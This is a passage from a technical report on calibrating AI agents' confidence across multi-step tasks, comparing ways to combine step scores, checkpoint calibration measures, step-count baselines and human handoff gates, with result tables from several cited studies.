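Overconfidence makes the first bracket positive, which raises the estimate. If errors cluster in the same tasks, the second bracket is also positive, but the formula subtracts it, so clustering makes the estimate too low. Slight overconfidence at each step compounds quickly. Over twenty steps, multiplying a confidence of 0.97 per step gives 0.54, while multiplying a success rate of 0.95 gives 0.36. Roelofs and colleagues found that a gap as small as the 0.02 at each step is hard to detect.

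To measure both effects, Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, chains of four unrelated questions. A chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. The questions came from GSM8K (school math problems) or TriviaQA (trivia questions). The model answered each chain's questions either in one conversation or in separate ones, with 150 chains in each condition.

| Condition | Step accuracy | Step ECE | Chains fully right | ECE of the product | ECE of a fitted model |
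|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one conversation | 78.2% | 0.175 | 42.0% | 0.420 | 0.145 |
| Mathematics, separate | 79.2% | 0.184 | 38.0% | 0.528 | 0.039 |
| Trivia, one conversation | 74.0% | 0.159 | 29.3% | 0.361 | 0.132 |
| Trivia, separate | 73.0% | 0.203 | 28.7% | 0.466 | 0.175 |

Multiplying the steps' confidence scores made the calibration error two to three times as large. For mathematics in one conversation, the product of the scores averaged 0.840, the product of the step success rates was 0.372, and the real success rate was 0.420. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 0.468, while dependence between steps offset only 0.048 of that. Step errors were clearly correlated only in this condition, and the correlation was weak (0.089).

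The last column supports the same explanation. The fitted model is a logistic regression whose inputs are the number of steps and the mean, minimum, maximum and product of their scores. It doesn't model dependence between steps, but it removed most of the error by learning how overconfident the scores were. Its lower ECE doesn't show that it could tell good chains from bad ones.

The experiment was unlikely to find strong dependence because its questions were unrelated. In a real task, later steps use the results of earlier ones, so Lin and colleagues also tested agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks such as cleaning an apple and putting it in the fridge. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at 134 different games, with a limit of 50 steps per attempt. A planning program included with ALFWorld calculated how many steps remained to the goal, and a step counted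 as right if it did not increase that number.

By step 20, the product of the step success rates was 0.490, but the share of runs with no wrong step was 0.622. By step 50, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. Errors clustered in the same runs, as they would if some games were harder or if one mistake led to another. Comparing repeated attempts at the same game, which removes differences in difficulty, lowered the correlation between a step's result and the run's earlier record from 0.079 to 0.035. Difficulty therefore probably accounted for much of the correlation.

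The size of the correlation depended heavily on what counted as a right step. The table shows the correlation for repeated attempts at the same game, with Llama-3.1-8B as a second agent.

| A step counts as right if it | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| does not move the agent further from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| is an action the environment allows | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| brings the agent closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

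Dependence hardly shows up under the most lenient definition, because nearly every step passes it. The definition is also a poor guide to whether the task succeeds. A run that uses all 50 steps has almost always failed, yet more than a quarter of these runs contained no wrong step by this definition. An agent can fail just by opening and closing the same cupboard. The values 0.490 and 0.622 therefore concern wrong steps so far, and neither is the task's success rate, which was 51.4 percent.

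Overconfidence can offset the effect of dependence between steps, but Qwen was underconfident in ALFWorld. Its average confidence in its steps was 20 to 30 points below the share that were right, by the lenient definition. Underconfidence and clustered errors both make the product of the step confidences too low.

When the two effects oppose each other, correcting only one can make the estimate worse. In the mix of easy and hard requests, 66 percent of tasks succeed. An agent that gives 0.98 at every step is overconfident by 3 points per step, but the product over twenty steps is 0.67, almost exactly right. If the shop recalibrates the step scores to the true 0.95, the product falls to 0.36. The two effects may also cancel out over twenty steps but not over ten or forty.

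### Turning step scores into one score

There are several other ways to summarise the steps' confidences. Suppose an agent handles a refund in four steps, with confidences of 0.95, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.97, and the shop's threshold is 0.75.

| Summary | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.97 | accept |
| Average | 0.86 | accept |
| Weakest step | 0.60 | defer |
| Product | 0.50 | defer |

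The best summary depends on what happened at step 2. If the agent was unsure of a search result but later confirmed it, the 0.60 no longer matters, and the last step's confidence is the better summary. If the agent guessed which of two orders the customer meant and never checked, the refund is about as doubtful as the guess, so the lowest step confidence is the better summary.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these summaries in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a product that fits an instruction. The table gives results for a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 29.3 percent of WebShop tasks.

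| Summary | ALFWorld ECE | ALFWorld AUROC | WebShop ECE | WebShop AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.306 | 0.913 | 0.335 | 0.863 |
| Average | 0.286 | 0.783 | 0.342 | 0.758 |
| Weakest step | 0.255 | 0.667 | 0.329 | 0.608 |

The weakest step has the lowest ECE in both environments but by far the worst ranking. Taking the minimum lowers every score, which offsets some of the agent's overconfidence but adds no information about which tasks will fail. None of the three works well as a probability. In ALFWorld, their Brier scores were between 0.236 and 0.272, worse than the 0.232 from giving every task the average success rate. The shop should therefore choose the last step for its ranking and recalibrate it, despite the weakest step's lower ECE.

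The good result for the last step's confidence is also evidence against using the running product of step confidences. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues use that product, or the lowest step confidence so far, to approximate the chance that a trajectory is still free of critical errors. Neither measure can rise as a task goes on, so an agent that corrects a mistake never regains the lost confidence, whereas the last-step score can rise again.

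Their method changes the step scores themselves. In one version, the agent keeps its earlier confidences and the reasons for them in its working memory, where they can influence later steps. In ALFWorld, this lowered the weakest step's ECE from 0.255 to 0.104 and raised its AUROC from 0.667 to 0.807. The last step's AUROC rose from 0.913 to 0.963. A plausible explanation is that an unresolved doubt from step 2 now lowers the confidence at step 3.

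A developer can also use data to find which parts of a trajectory matter. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculate 48 features from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own text. The features cover how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, its values at the first and last steps, and the length of the trajectory. A logistic regression then turns either all the features or only the most useful ones into a probability of success.

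The table compares the reduced version with simpler scores on three sets of questions, answered by agents that can search the web and run code. SimpleQA contains factual questions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains very hard questions from many fields. Each cell gives ECE followed by AUROC.

| Score | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.101 / 0.699 | 0.424 / 0.614 | 0.686 / 0.604 |
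| Last step, temperature-scaled | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.436 / 0.628 |
| Average over the trajectory | 0.110 / 0.692 | 0.414 / 0.649 | 0.685 / 0.551 |
| Fitted model | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

The fitted model is best on every measure, but it improves calibration much more than ranking. On HLE, ECE fell from 0.686 to 0.031, while AUROC rose only from 0.604 to 0.644. A team that sets its threshold by search would gain little on HLE. The ECE of 0.031 is also somewhat uncertain, because another language model graded the answers and agreed with human experts only 90 to 95 percent of the time.

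The fitted model does not always work on new kinds of task. When the researchers fitted it to SimpleQA and used it on GPQA, its ECE was 0.304 and its AUROC 0.629, both clearly worse than after fitting it to GPQA. When they fitted it to MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and used it on HLE, its ECE was 0.504, but its AUROC was 0.645, as good as after direct fitting. They suggest that multiple-choice questions lead to different patterns of reasoning, but that doesn't explain why the calibration got worse and the ranking didn't. A simpler explanation is that HLE is much harder than MMLU-Pro, so the same features go with a lower chance of success. In that case, recalibrating on some HLE outcomes should correct most of the calibration error.

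Zhang, Xiong and Wu also fitted the model to seven sets of questions together and tested it on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require planning and several tools. It reached an ECE of 0.118 and an AUROC of 0.647. A model fitted to GAIA itself had a slightly worse ECE, 0.142, but a better AUROC, 0.686. They emphasise the lower ECE as evidence for a general-purpose calibrator, but the model fitted to GAIA looks better for a gate whose threshold is chosen by search. With only 165 tasks, neither difference is certain.

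Other methods model the course of a task directly. According to Lin and colleagues, a method called SAUP gives more weight to the uncertainty of steps that matter more in the current situation. Tran-Truong and Le describe a task as a series of moves between a few states, two of which are final success and final failure. Suppose an agent's search finds the right order 80 percent of the time, finds nothing and has to be repeated 15 percent of the time, and leads to the wrong order 5 percent of the time. If the right order leads to the right refund 95 percent of the time, the chance of success from the start is

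0.80 / (1 − 0.15) × 0.95 = 0.89

Multiplying the success rates of the two steps gives only 0.76, because it treats every repeated search as a failure. The method assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past, so a first and a third search in the shop would need separate states if their chances of success differ.

### Which scores come too late?

The last-step score, the average or weakest step over a whole trajectory, and the score from the model with 48 features are all available only once the agent has proposed its last step. If the agent only answers a question, this is early enough, because the shop can hold the answer until an employee has read it. But if the agent pays a refund at step 15 and sends a confirmation email at step 20, a low score at step 20 can stop the email but not the refund.

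This timing may also partly explain the high AUROC of the last step in ALFWorld. Attempts in that test ended after at most 50 steps. An agent still looking for the apple at step 50 has good reason to be doubtful, but that doubt would have been more useful at step 10.

Before each action, the shop can calculate the running product, the average so far and the weakest step so far. These scores differ from the ones in the tables, so a good result for a whole trajectory doesn't show that these will work. A threshold on the weakest step so far is the same as a threshold on each step. If it is set at 0.75, the shop takes over at the first step below 0.75, but never during a task with twenty steps at 0.95. With the same threshold on the running product, the shop would take over every task with steps at 0.95 at step 6, when the product falls below 0.75, however well the task was going.

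The running product also leaves out the steps that remain. After three steps at 0.95 it is 0.86, which is at best the chance that nothing has gone wrong yet. If seventeen similar, independent steps remain, the chance of finishing the whole task without an error is only 0.36.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu suggest applying their features to unfinished trajectories. That would give the shop a score in time, but the developer couldn't reuse a model fitted to finished trajectories as is. At step 5 of an unfinished task, the "last step" is not a conclusion, and the number of steps so far is not the final length. The developer would have to refit the model on trajectories cut off at different points, each labelled with the task's eventual outcome.

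## At which points of a task should an agent's confidence be tested, and against what?

If a shop's agent pays a refund at step 15, the shop has to decide by then whether an employee should step in. It therefore needs to test the agent's confidence at checkpoints, the points in a task where an employee could be brought in. At each checkpoint, the agent should estimate how likely the whole task is to succeed, because its confidence can be calibrated for single steps without being calibrated for the whole task.

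### One calibration error for all checkpoints

Lin and colleagues extend expected calibration error (ECE) to checkpoints by pairing each forecast with the final outcome of its task and calculating ordinary ECE over all the pairs. A task with twenty checkpoints contributes twenty pairs, all with the same outcome, so long tasks count for more than short ones. They also report a version that weights every task equally.

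They tested the measure on 300 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Qwen2.5-32B could search for an article or answer at each step, up to six steps, and got 65.7 percent of the questions right. Its 954 forecasts had a checkpoint ECE of 0.125, or 0.147 when every task is weighted equally. The table breaks the forecasts down by step. A positive signed gap means overconfidence.

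| Step | Success rate | Mean forecast | Signed gap | Signed gap after recalibration | Tasks still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% | 49.0% | −0.166 | −0.072 | 300 |
| 2 | 65.9% | 63.4% | −0.025 | −0.027 | 299 |
| 3 | 68.0% | 84.2% | +0.163 | +0.014 | 256 |
| 4 | 34.5% | 62.4% | +0.278 | +0.263 | 55 |
| 5 | 27.6% | 55.9% | +0.283 | +0.316 | 29 |
| 6 | 13.3% | 45.3% | +0.320 | +0.414 | 15 |

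The agent is too doubtful at the start and far too confident at the end. Over all 954 forecasts, these errors almost cancel, leaving a signed gap of about +0.01. The checkpoint ECE is larger because it ignores the direction of the errors, but it doesn't show at which steps they occur. Opposite errors at different steps can also still cancel within a bin.

Forecast errors late in a task matter most for deciding when a human takes over. Steps 4 to 6 supply only a tenth of the forecasts, but the 55 tasks that get that far include about a third of all the failures. The forecast is nearly the same at step 6 as at step 1, while the success rate falls from 66 to 13 percent. The agent finishes most of the questions it can answer within three steps, and it doesn't lower its forecast enough when it is still searching after that.

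The samples at late steps are small. Only two of the 15 tasks that reached step 6 succeeded, so the true success rate there could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 percent. Combining steps gives a more reliable result. The signed gap was −0.096 over the first two steps (95 percent interval −0.149 to −0.041) and +0.286 over the last three (+0.144 to +0.415).

Lin and colleagues recalibrated the forecasts by fitting one isotonic regression to all steps. This cut the checkpoint ECE to 0.028 and shrank the gaps at steps 1 and 3, but the low ECE hid a gap at step 6 that had grown to +0.414. The same forecast means different things at different steps, so a single correction mostly fits the early steps, which have the most data.

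One might instead calculate the ECE separately for each step and report the largest value. Lin and colleagues did so but left out steps with fewer than 30 forecasts, which removed steps 5 and 6. The largest remaining value was 2.3 times the pooled one, but in a simulation with the same sample sizes, a perfectly calibrated forecast typically had a ratio of 2.2, because chance inflates ECE in small groups. Chance pushes the signed gap up as often as down, so the signed gap is usable with far fewer tasks. The shop should report it for every step, along with the number of tasks used to calculate it.

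The gaps also depend on how progress is measured. Many studies use the fraction of the run completed instead of the step number. On HotpotQA, the agent looks underconfident at the start when progress is measured by step number, but overconfident in the first quarter of its runs when it is measured by fraction. A three-step run has no checkpoint in its first quarter, so the first-quarter results come only from the 55 long runs, most of which failed. A rule for handing over to a human during a run can't use this scale because nobody knows at step 1 how long the run will be.

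### The same test on other agents

Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also ran two small open models for up to 50 steps in ALFWorld, the simulated household from the last section. In the table, "early" and "late" mean the first two and last three steps on HotpotQA, and the first ten and last ten in ALFWorld.

| Agent and task | Success rate | Checkpoint ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
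|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, but its forecasts were worse calibrated and too high at every step. The estimate of its overconfidence late in a run is based on only 13 forecasts. All four agents shifted toward overconfidence as their runs went on, although two started out underconfident.

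Late in Qwen3.5-9B's ALFWorld runs, its forecast of task success was 42 points too high, while its confidence in its current step was 31 points too low. The shop therefore can't test one of these scores and assume the other has a similar error.

The ALFWorld runs also show why early checkpoints matter. In runs where the agent took a step away from its goal, the first such step came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both agents gave that step a confidence of about 0.85. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake. But no more than one in ten went on to succeed, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps the agent used to undo the mistake.

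### Does the forecast add anything to the step count?

An agent's forecast should at least beat a rule that doesn't depend on what the agent is doing. Lin and colleagues use a step-count baseline, a logistic regression that predicts success from the number of steps so far. At step 30 in ALFWorld, it gives every attempt the same chance of success, whether the agent is carrying the apple to the fridge or opening the same cupboard for the tenth time.

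| Agent | Forecast | Checkpoint ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Stated | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Stated, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.549 |
| | Step count | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stated | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| | Stated, recalibrated | below 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
| | Step count | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

The step count beats both agents' stated forecasts on every measure. It works well here because successful attempts end early and failed ones tend to run to the limit. Qwen averaged 16.3 steps and a 96.7 percent success rate on the easiest kind of task, compared with 46.1 steps and 13.5 percent on the hardest.

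Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is well below chance, so its forecasts tended to be higher at checkpoints of failed attempts than at those of successful ones. Recalibration brought its calibration error to almost zero by giving nearly every checkpoint the same forecast. Isotonic regression can't reverse a ranking, so the best fit available was nearly flat. Always forecasting the overall checkpoint success rate of 11.0 percent would give the same Brier score as the recalibrated forecasts, 0.098. Reversing the original forecasts' ranking would give an AUROC of 0.707, which is still lower than the step count's.

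Llama's forecasts probably rank attempts badly in part because they rise as the attempts go on. The mean forecast rose from about 0.6 in the first ten steps to more than 0.83 in the last ten, while the attempts still running became less likely to succeed. An AUROC over all checkpoints includes pairs such as a successful attempt at step 5 and a failed one at step 45, and the rising forecasts put most such pairs in the wrong order. Llama's forecasts may rank two attempts better when both are at the same step, such as step 20.

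The right comparison depends on when the gate can act. If it acts at one fixed step, the shop should calculate the AUROC of the agent's confidence at that step. Every task has the same step count there, so the step count's AUROC is exactly 0.5. If the gate can act at any step, the shop should compare the AUROC of confidence with that of the step count over all steps, because a simple step limit might work just as well.

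On HotpotQA the step count was much less useful. For Qwen2.5-32B, its AUROC was 0.562 and the stated forecast's was 0.591, a difference too small to show which is better. Gemini's runs were so short and similar in length that the step count's AUROC was 0.495. The stated forecast was clearly better at ranking Gemini's runs, but its calibration was far worse than the step count's.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) also uses this kind of baseline for coding agents, comparing its trained failure monitor with a control that scores runs by step count alone and setting both thresholds in the same way. But *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 coding runs in which Mehtiyev and Assunção found that longer runs fail more often overall, but less often after controlling for task difficulty. If so, a time limit would mostly pick out hard tasks, and among attempts at the same task it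 could stop the ones more likely to succeed.

The baseline must not use the final length of the run, which nobody knows while the agent is working. Adding the final length raised the baseline's AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.562 to 0.645. For Llama in ALFWorld, it raised the AUROC by 0.217, almost to 1, because an attempt that uses all 50 steps has nearly always failed. A developer who makes this mistake may reject a useful forecast because it scored lower than a baseline that used information available only after the run ended.

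### A hard task or a failing attempt?

A forecast of success can be higher on successful attempts because their tasks are easier, because the agent is doing well this time, or because of how far the attempt has progressed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separates these explanations with four comparisons, each yielding an AUROC.

| Comparison | What it compares | What can raise the AUROC |
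|---|---|---|
| Pooled | any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one | difficulty, position and this attempt's progress |
| Between tasks | the average forecast for each task | difficulty |
| Within a task | successful and failed attempts at the same task | position and this attempt's progress |
| Within a task, same step | the same attempts, at equal step numbers | this attempt's progress |

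Hathidara used these comparisons to find out what an agent learns when trained to forecast. In each round of training, Qwen2.5-7B attempted a few ALFWorld tasks six times each. For each step, the agent then received a reward based on the Brier score, 1 − (forecast − outcome)². It also received a reward for completing tasks. Four versions of the training added different terms to spread the forecasts out, keep them away from 0 and 1, or give successes and failures equal weight.

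Training reduced ECE over all steps from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of this reduction came from learning that success is rare, as Hathidara points out. The mean forecast fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. The agent succeeded in about 20 percent of its attempts, but only about 5 percent of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because the failed ones were longer. Always forecasting that share would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, depending on the version. The trained agents' Brier scores were in the same range, so over all steps their forecasts were hardly better than a constant forecast.

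They did better early in the task, when a handoff would be most useful. In the first three steps, their Brier scores were between 0.137 and 0.157, while a constant prediction would score between 0.15 and 0.16. The table shows how training affected each kind of AUROC.

| Comparison | Steps | Untrained | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | first three | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between tasks | first three | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
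| Within a task | first three | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Within a task, same step | all | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 |

The pooled AUROC improved in all four versions by more than chance would explain. The between-task figure also rose in all four, though clearly in only one. The agent did not get noticeably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both good and bad attempts before and after training, but the intervals still rule out a gain of more than about 0.06 over the first three steps.

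Training raised pooled AUROC from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700 even at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback. In a separate check without random sampling, the untrained agent had given the same first forecast, 0.50, on all 64 tasks, so training taught it to recognise hard tasks sooner.

The step count again shows that figures pooled over all steps can mislead. Its pooled AUROC was 0.817 on the untrained agent's runs, higher than the 0.740 for the agent's own confidence, and it also beat the confidence of each trained version. In the first three steps, its AUROC fell to 0.499.

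The one apparent exception was TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games, where training raised the within-task AUROC by 0.070 over the first three steps. But the trained agent's AUROC was still only 0.506, so its confidence barely distinguished its good attempts from its bad ones. Hathidara also couldn't separate the effect of the calibration reward from the effect of the trained agent stating its confidence in the required format more often.

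Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, reach a similar result with far more data and larger models. They analysed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents, including one built on a model with 480 billion parameters. They trained separate monitors to predict success from the start of each run, rather than asking the agents for a forecast. After 20,000 tokens of transcript, 88 percent of the runs in the main dataset had already executed a test command, but a monitor built from a small language model still had a within-task AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level (95 percent interval 0.48 to 0.51). Attempts at the same task usually ended the same way, with a correlation between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the agent, so a monitor can rank runs fairly well overall just by recognising hard tasks.

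That ability is useful for a handoff gate, because a request that is hard for the agent should go to an employee however the current attempt is going. But the shop could defer such a request before the agent starts and save the cost of the attempt. Checking the forecast again at step 10 is worthwhile only if the work so far has improved it. To find out, the shop can compare it with the same agent's forecast at step 1 of the same tasks.

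### Larger models and longer tasks

The long runs that Lin et al. and Hathidara studied all came from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, working in simulated environments, and Gemini's HotpotQA runs averaged only 2.7 steps. Other researchers have tested larger models on longer tasks, but most measured progress as a fraction of the finished run.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, gave research questions to five open models with 27 billion to one trillion parameters, allowing up to 80 searches and page visits per attempt. The models stated their confidence at every step. The average AUROC of these confidence ratings was 0.60 halfway through a run, still below 0.70 at 90 percent of the way through, and 0.85 at the end. Mean confidence fell from 77 percent halfway through to 65 percent at the end, but only 31 percent of the runs succeeded.

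Agents often abandon one line of search for another, which may explain why their confidence in the first is a poor guide to whether the final answer is correct. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web searching, 87 percent of runs contained at least one detected switch. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 just before the last switch, but rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it. The same pattern appeared among tasks of similar difficulty.

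If their account is right, early confidence should also be more useful where an agent can't easily start over. They tested three of the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks in which commands change files and so constrain later steps. The models switched direction less often there, and the AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78. A refund agent spends its first steps looking things up, so the web research results may be a better guide to how useful its early confidence is.

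Two studies used proprietary models that were near the frontier at the time but have since been replaced. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. At three points in each run, a second copy of the same model read the work so far and estimated the chance of success. Each cell gives the signed gap, then AUROC.

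| Model | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | +0.32 / 0.53 | +0.28 / 0.51 | +0.12 / 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.65 / 0.49 | +0.58 / 0.64 | +0.45 / 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.31 / 0.62 | +0.10 / 0.52 | −0.10 / 0.52 |

Overconfidence shrank as the runs progressed, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found. How progress is measured may explain part of the difference. When it is measured as a percentage of each run, every attempt stays in the sample, so the success rate is the same at 75 percent as at 25 percent. When it is measured in steps, many of the successful attempts have finished and left the sample by step 40 of 50.

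A smaller gap did not make the estimates more useful for deciding when a human should take over. Average confidence fell by about the same amount on successful and failed attempts, and the two averages stayed within 0.05 of each other. Halfway through, Claude had a signed gap of only +0.10 but an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance. With 100 tasks, each AUROC could easily be off by 0.1, so the differences between models may not be real.

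In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), ten OpenAI and Claude models forecast their own success after every tool call while working on 499 easier coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, as their confidence increased quickly on tasks they eventually solved, then fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly caught up on tasks they didn't solve. For most of the OpenAI models, AUROC increased throughout.

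Claude models became more confident in one study and less confident in the other. The studies used different models and tasks, but the results may also differ because of who made the estimate. An agent judging its own unfinished work may be more easily convinced by its plan than a second copy told to check the record for signs of confusion. Neither team reported comparing repeated attempts at the same task, so their figures don't show whether a forecast reflects the attempt or only the difficulty of the task.

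### Running the test

The gate has to be off during the test. Suppose it normally hands an employee every task whose forecast falls below 0.5 at step 5. Later checkpoints would then include only tasks with a forecast of at least 0.5 at step 5, and the outcome of every other task would depend on the employee who finished it. Lin and colleagues recommend disabling the gate or correcting for this selection. The shop can run the agent on old requests in a copy of its systems where no money moves.

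The shop should then use the recorded forecasts to work out when the gate would have acted, and calculate the signed gap at those moments as well as at fixed steps. A forecast can be perfectly calibrated at every step and still be miscalibrated at the moments when a gate acts, if the gate acts the first time the forecast drops. Suppose there are 1,000 ten-step tasks, half of which will succeed. At each step, a task that will succeed has an independent 80 percent chance of getting a forecast of 0.8, and otherwise gets 0.2. For a task that will fail, the chances are reversed. At any given step, 20 percent of the tasks with a forecast of 0.2 will succeed. But a gate that defers a task at its first forecast below 0.5 would stop practically all 500 failing tasks and 446 of the 500 that would have succeeded, since one low forecast in ten steps is enough. So 47 percent of the deferred tasks would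 have succeeded, although their forecast when deferred was 0.2. An agent that took its earlier forecasts into account would avoid this error.

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy at the moment an outside monitor stops a run because it is 95 percent sure of success or failure. The data cover ten agents on the same 500 coding tasks, and the monitor was never trained on the agent it was judging. The gaps were similar for most agents, but two stood out even after a correction for the agents' different success rates. The monitor's confidence was about 14 points too high when it predicted success for GPT-5-mini, and about 11 points too high when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. The first error would let bad runs pass without human review, and the second would send good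 runs to people. A test on Terminal-Bench did not confirm either pattern, so the errors may be specific to those coding tasks. A team that changes its agent should still check the gap again before relying on an old monitor.

The shop also has to treat each task as a single unit when it calculates how uncertain its results are. The 954 forecasts on HotpotQA share only 300 outcomes, so they carry less information than 954 separate cases. Lin and colleagues used a bootstrap, in which they drew 300 tasks at random with replacement, kept all the forecasts from each task drawn, and recalculated the measure. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. Drawing single forecasts instead would have made the interval for checkpoint ECE only slightly too narrow, at ±0.027 instead of ±0.032, but these tasks had about three steps each, and the error grows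 with longer tasks.

Repeated attempts at one task should also be kept together when sampling. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues sampled whole games, each with all its attempts. For their pooled results, Srinivasan and colleagues sampled whole software repositories, because coding tasks from the same repository may be hard for the same reasons.

The developer must refit any fitted model, such as a recalibration or the step-count baseline, in every round of the bootstrap. Otherwise the interval doesn't reflect how the fit would change with different tasks. On HotpotQA, refitting widened the interval for the baseline's checkpoint ECE from 0.038–0.083 to 0.025–0.127. Since the bootstrap can draw the same task more than once, the developer must also keep copies of a task together when splitting the data, or the model will be tested on tasks it was fitted on.

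A test with several forecasts and several measures will produce some differences by chance. Lin and colleagues made twelve comparisons with the step-count baseline on HotpotQA. Five were significant when tested individually, but only two remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. One of those two involved the baseline that knew the final length of the run. The stated forecast's small lead in ranking was one of the three differences that lost significance.

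## Does a score that predicts failure lead to better handoffs?

Even if a gate defers exactly the requests the agent would get wrong, a customer may still get the wrong refund, because the employee can make mistakes too. Selective risk counts errors only among accepted cases, and calibration and AUROC compare the score with the agent's success, so none of these measures includes the employee's decision. The cost formula from the first section also assumes that employees never err.

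### When the agent and the employee struggle with the same cases

Learning to defer is the problem of choosing between a model and a fallible person. Lin and colleagues trace it to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), who added the person's performance to the calculation. A gate should defer a case when

agent's expected loss > employee's expected loss + cost of the review.

If the agent is right with probability p and the employee with probability h, this is the same as

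p < h − c_r/c_w.

If the employee never errs, h is 1 and the formula reduces to Chow's rule, which gives a threshold of 0.75 when a review costs $5 and an error costs $20. If the employee gets 90 percent of every kind of request right, the threshold drops to 0.65. But if h varies from case to case, a single threshold may no longer work.

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests of three kinds, and the agent's confidence equals its true success rate on each kind. The last two columns show the expected cost per request, including the cost of errors that remain after a review.

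| Kind of request | Number | Agent right | Employee right | Accept | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photos | 600 | 95% | 98% | $1.00 | $5.40 |
| Disputed return dates | 200 | 60% | 99% | $8.00 | $5.20 |
| Blurred photos | 200 | 50% | 55% | $10.00 | $14.00 |

A gate at 0.75 accepts only the clear photos, with a selective risk of 5 percent. Employees get 92 of the 400 deferred requests wrong, which brings the total cost to $4,440. It would be $2,600 if they never erred. Accepting everything would cost $4,200, and no threshold costs less, because the only requests worth reviewing are in the middle of the confidence range. Reviewing just the disputed dates would cost $3,640. Recalibration can't help, since the score is already calibrated. The shop also needs an estimate of how likely the employee is to be right.

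The blurred photos are missing information, which another judge could not supply. Lin and colleagues distinguish deferral from clarification, in which the agent keeps control of the task and asks for what is missing. If asking the customer for a new photo costs $1 and raises the agent's success rate to 95 percent, each request with a blurred photo costs $2 instead of $10.

The larger language model in Li's test on medical trials, described earlier, had a similar problem and got more of the deferred questions wrong than the original model did.

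A developer can also train the model and the deferral rule together to minimise the model's loss on accepted cases plus the person's loss and the review cost on deferred ones. That total is hard to minimise directly, so developers use a smoother substitute. According to Lin and colleagues, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that common substitutes based on confidence can lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag solved this by making "defer" one of the answers the model can choose.

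All of these methods need a record of what employees decided on past requests and a right answer from some other source. Several tests in earlier sections used an employee's decision as the right answer, but doing that here would make every employee look perfect. For a blurred photo, the shop might have to wait for the delivery company's investigation to get the right answer.

### How accurate are reviewers?

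*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to other work cited in the paper, relying too much on the AI's answer is a central failure of human review, and required oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking. The meta-analysis is a good reason not to assume that a review fixes the error, but its average covers many ways of working together, so it doesn't show that a handoff gate will fail.

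*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that to step in, a person needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a correct understanding of the situation. Whether they can act in time also depends on how often they have to intervene and how much effort each case takes. The paper offers a framework and doesn't measure these effects, but it suggests that a reviewer's accuracy may depend on the gate's threshold.

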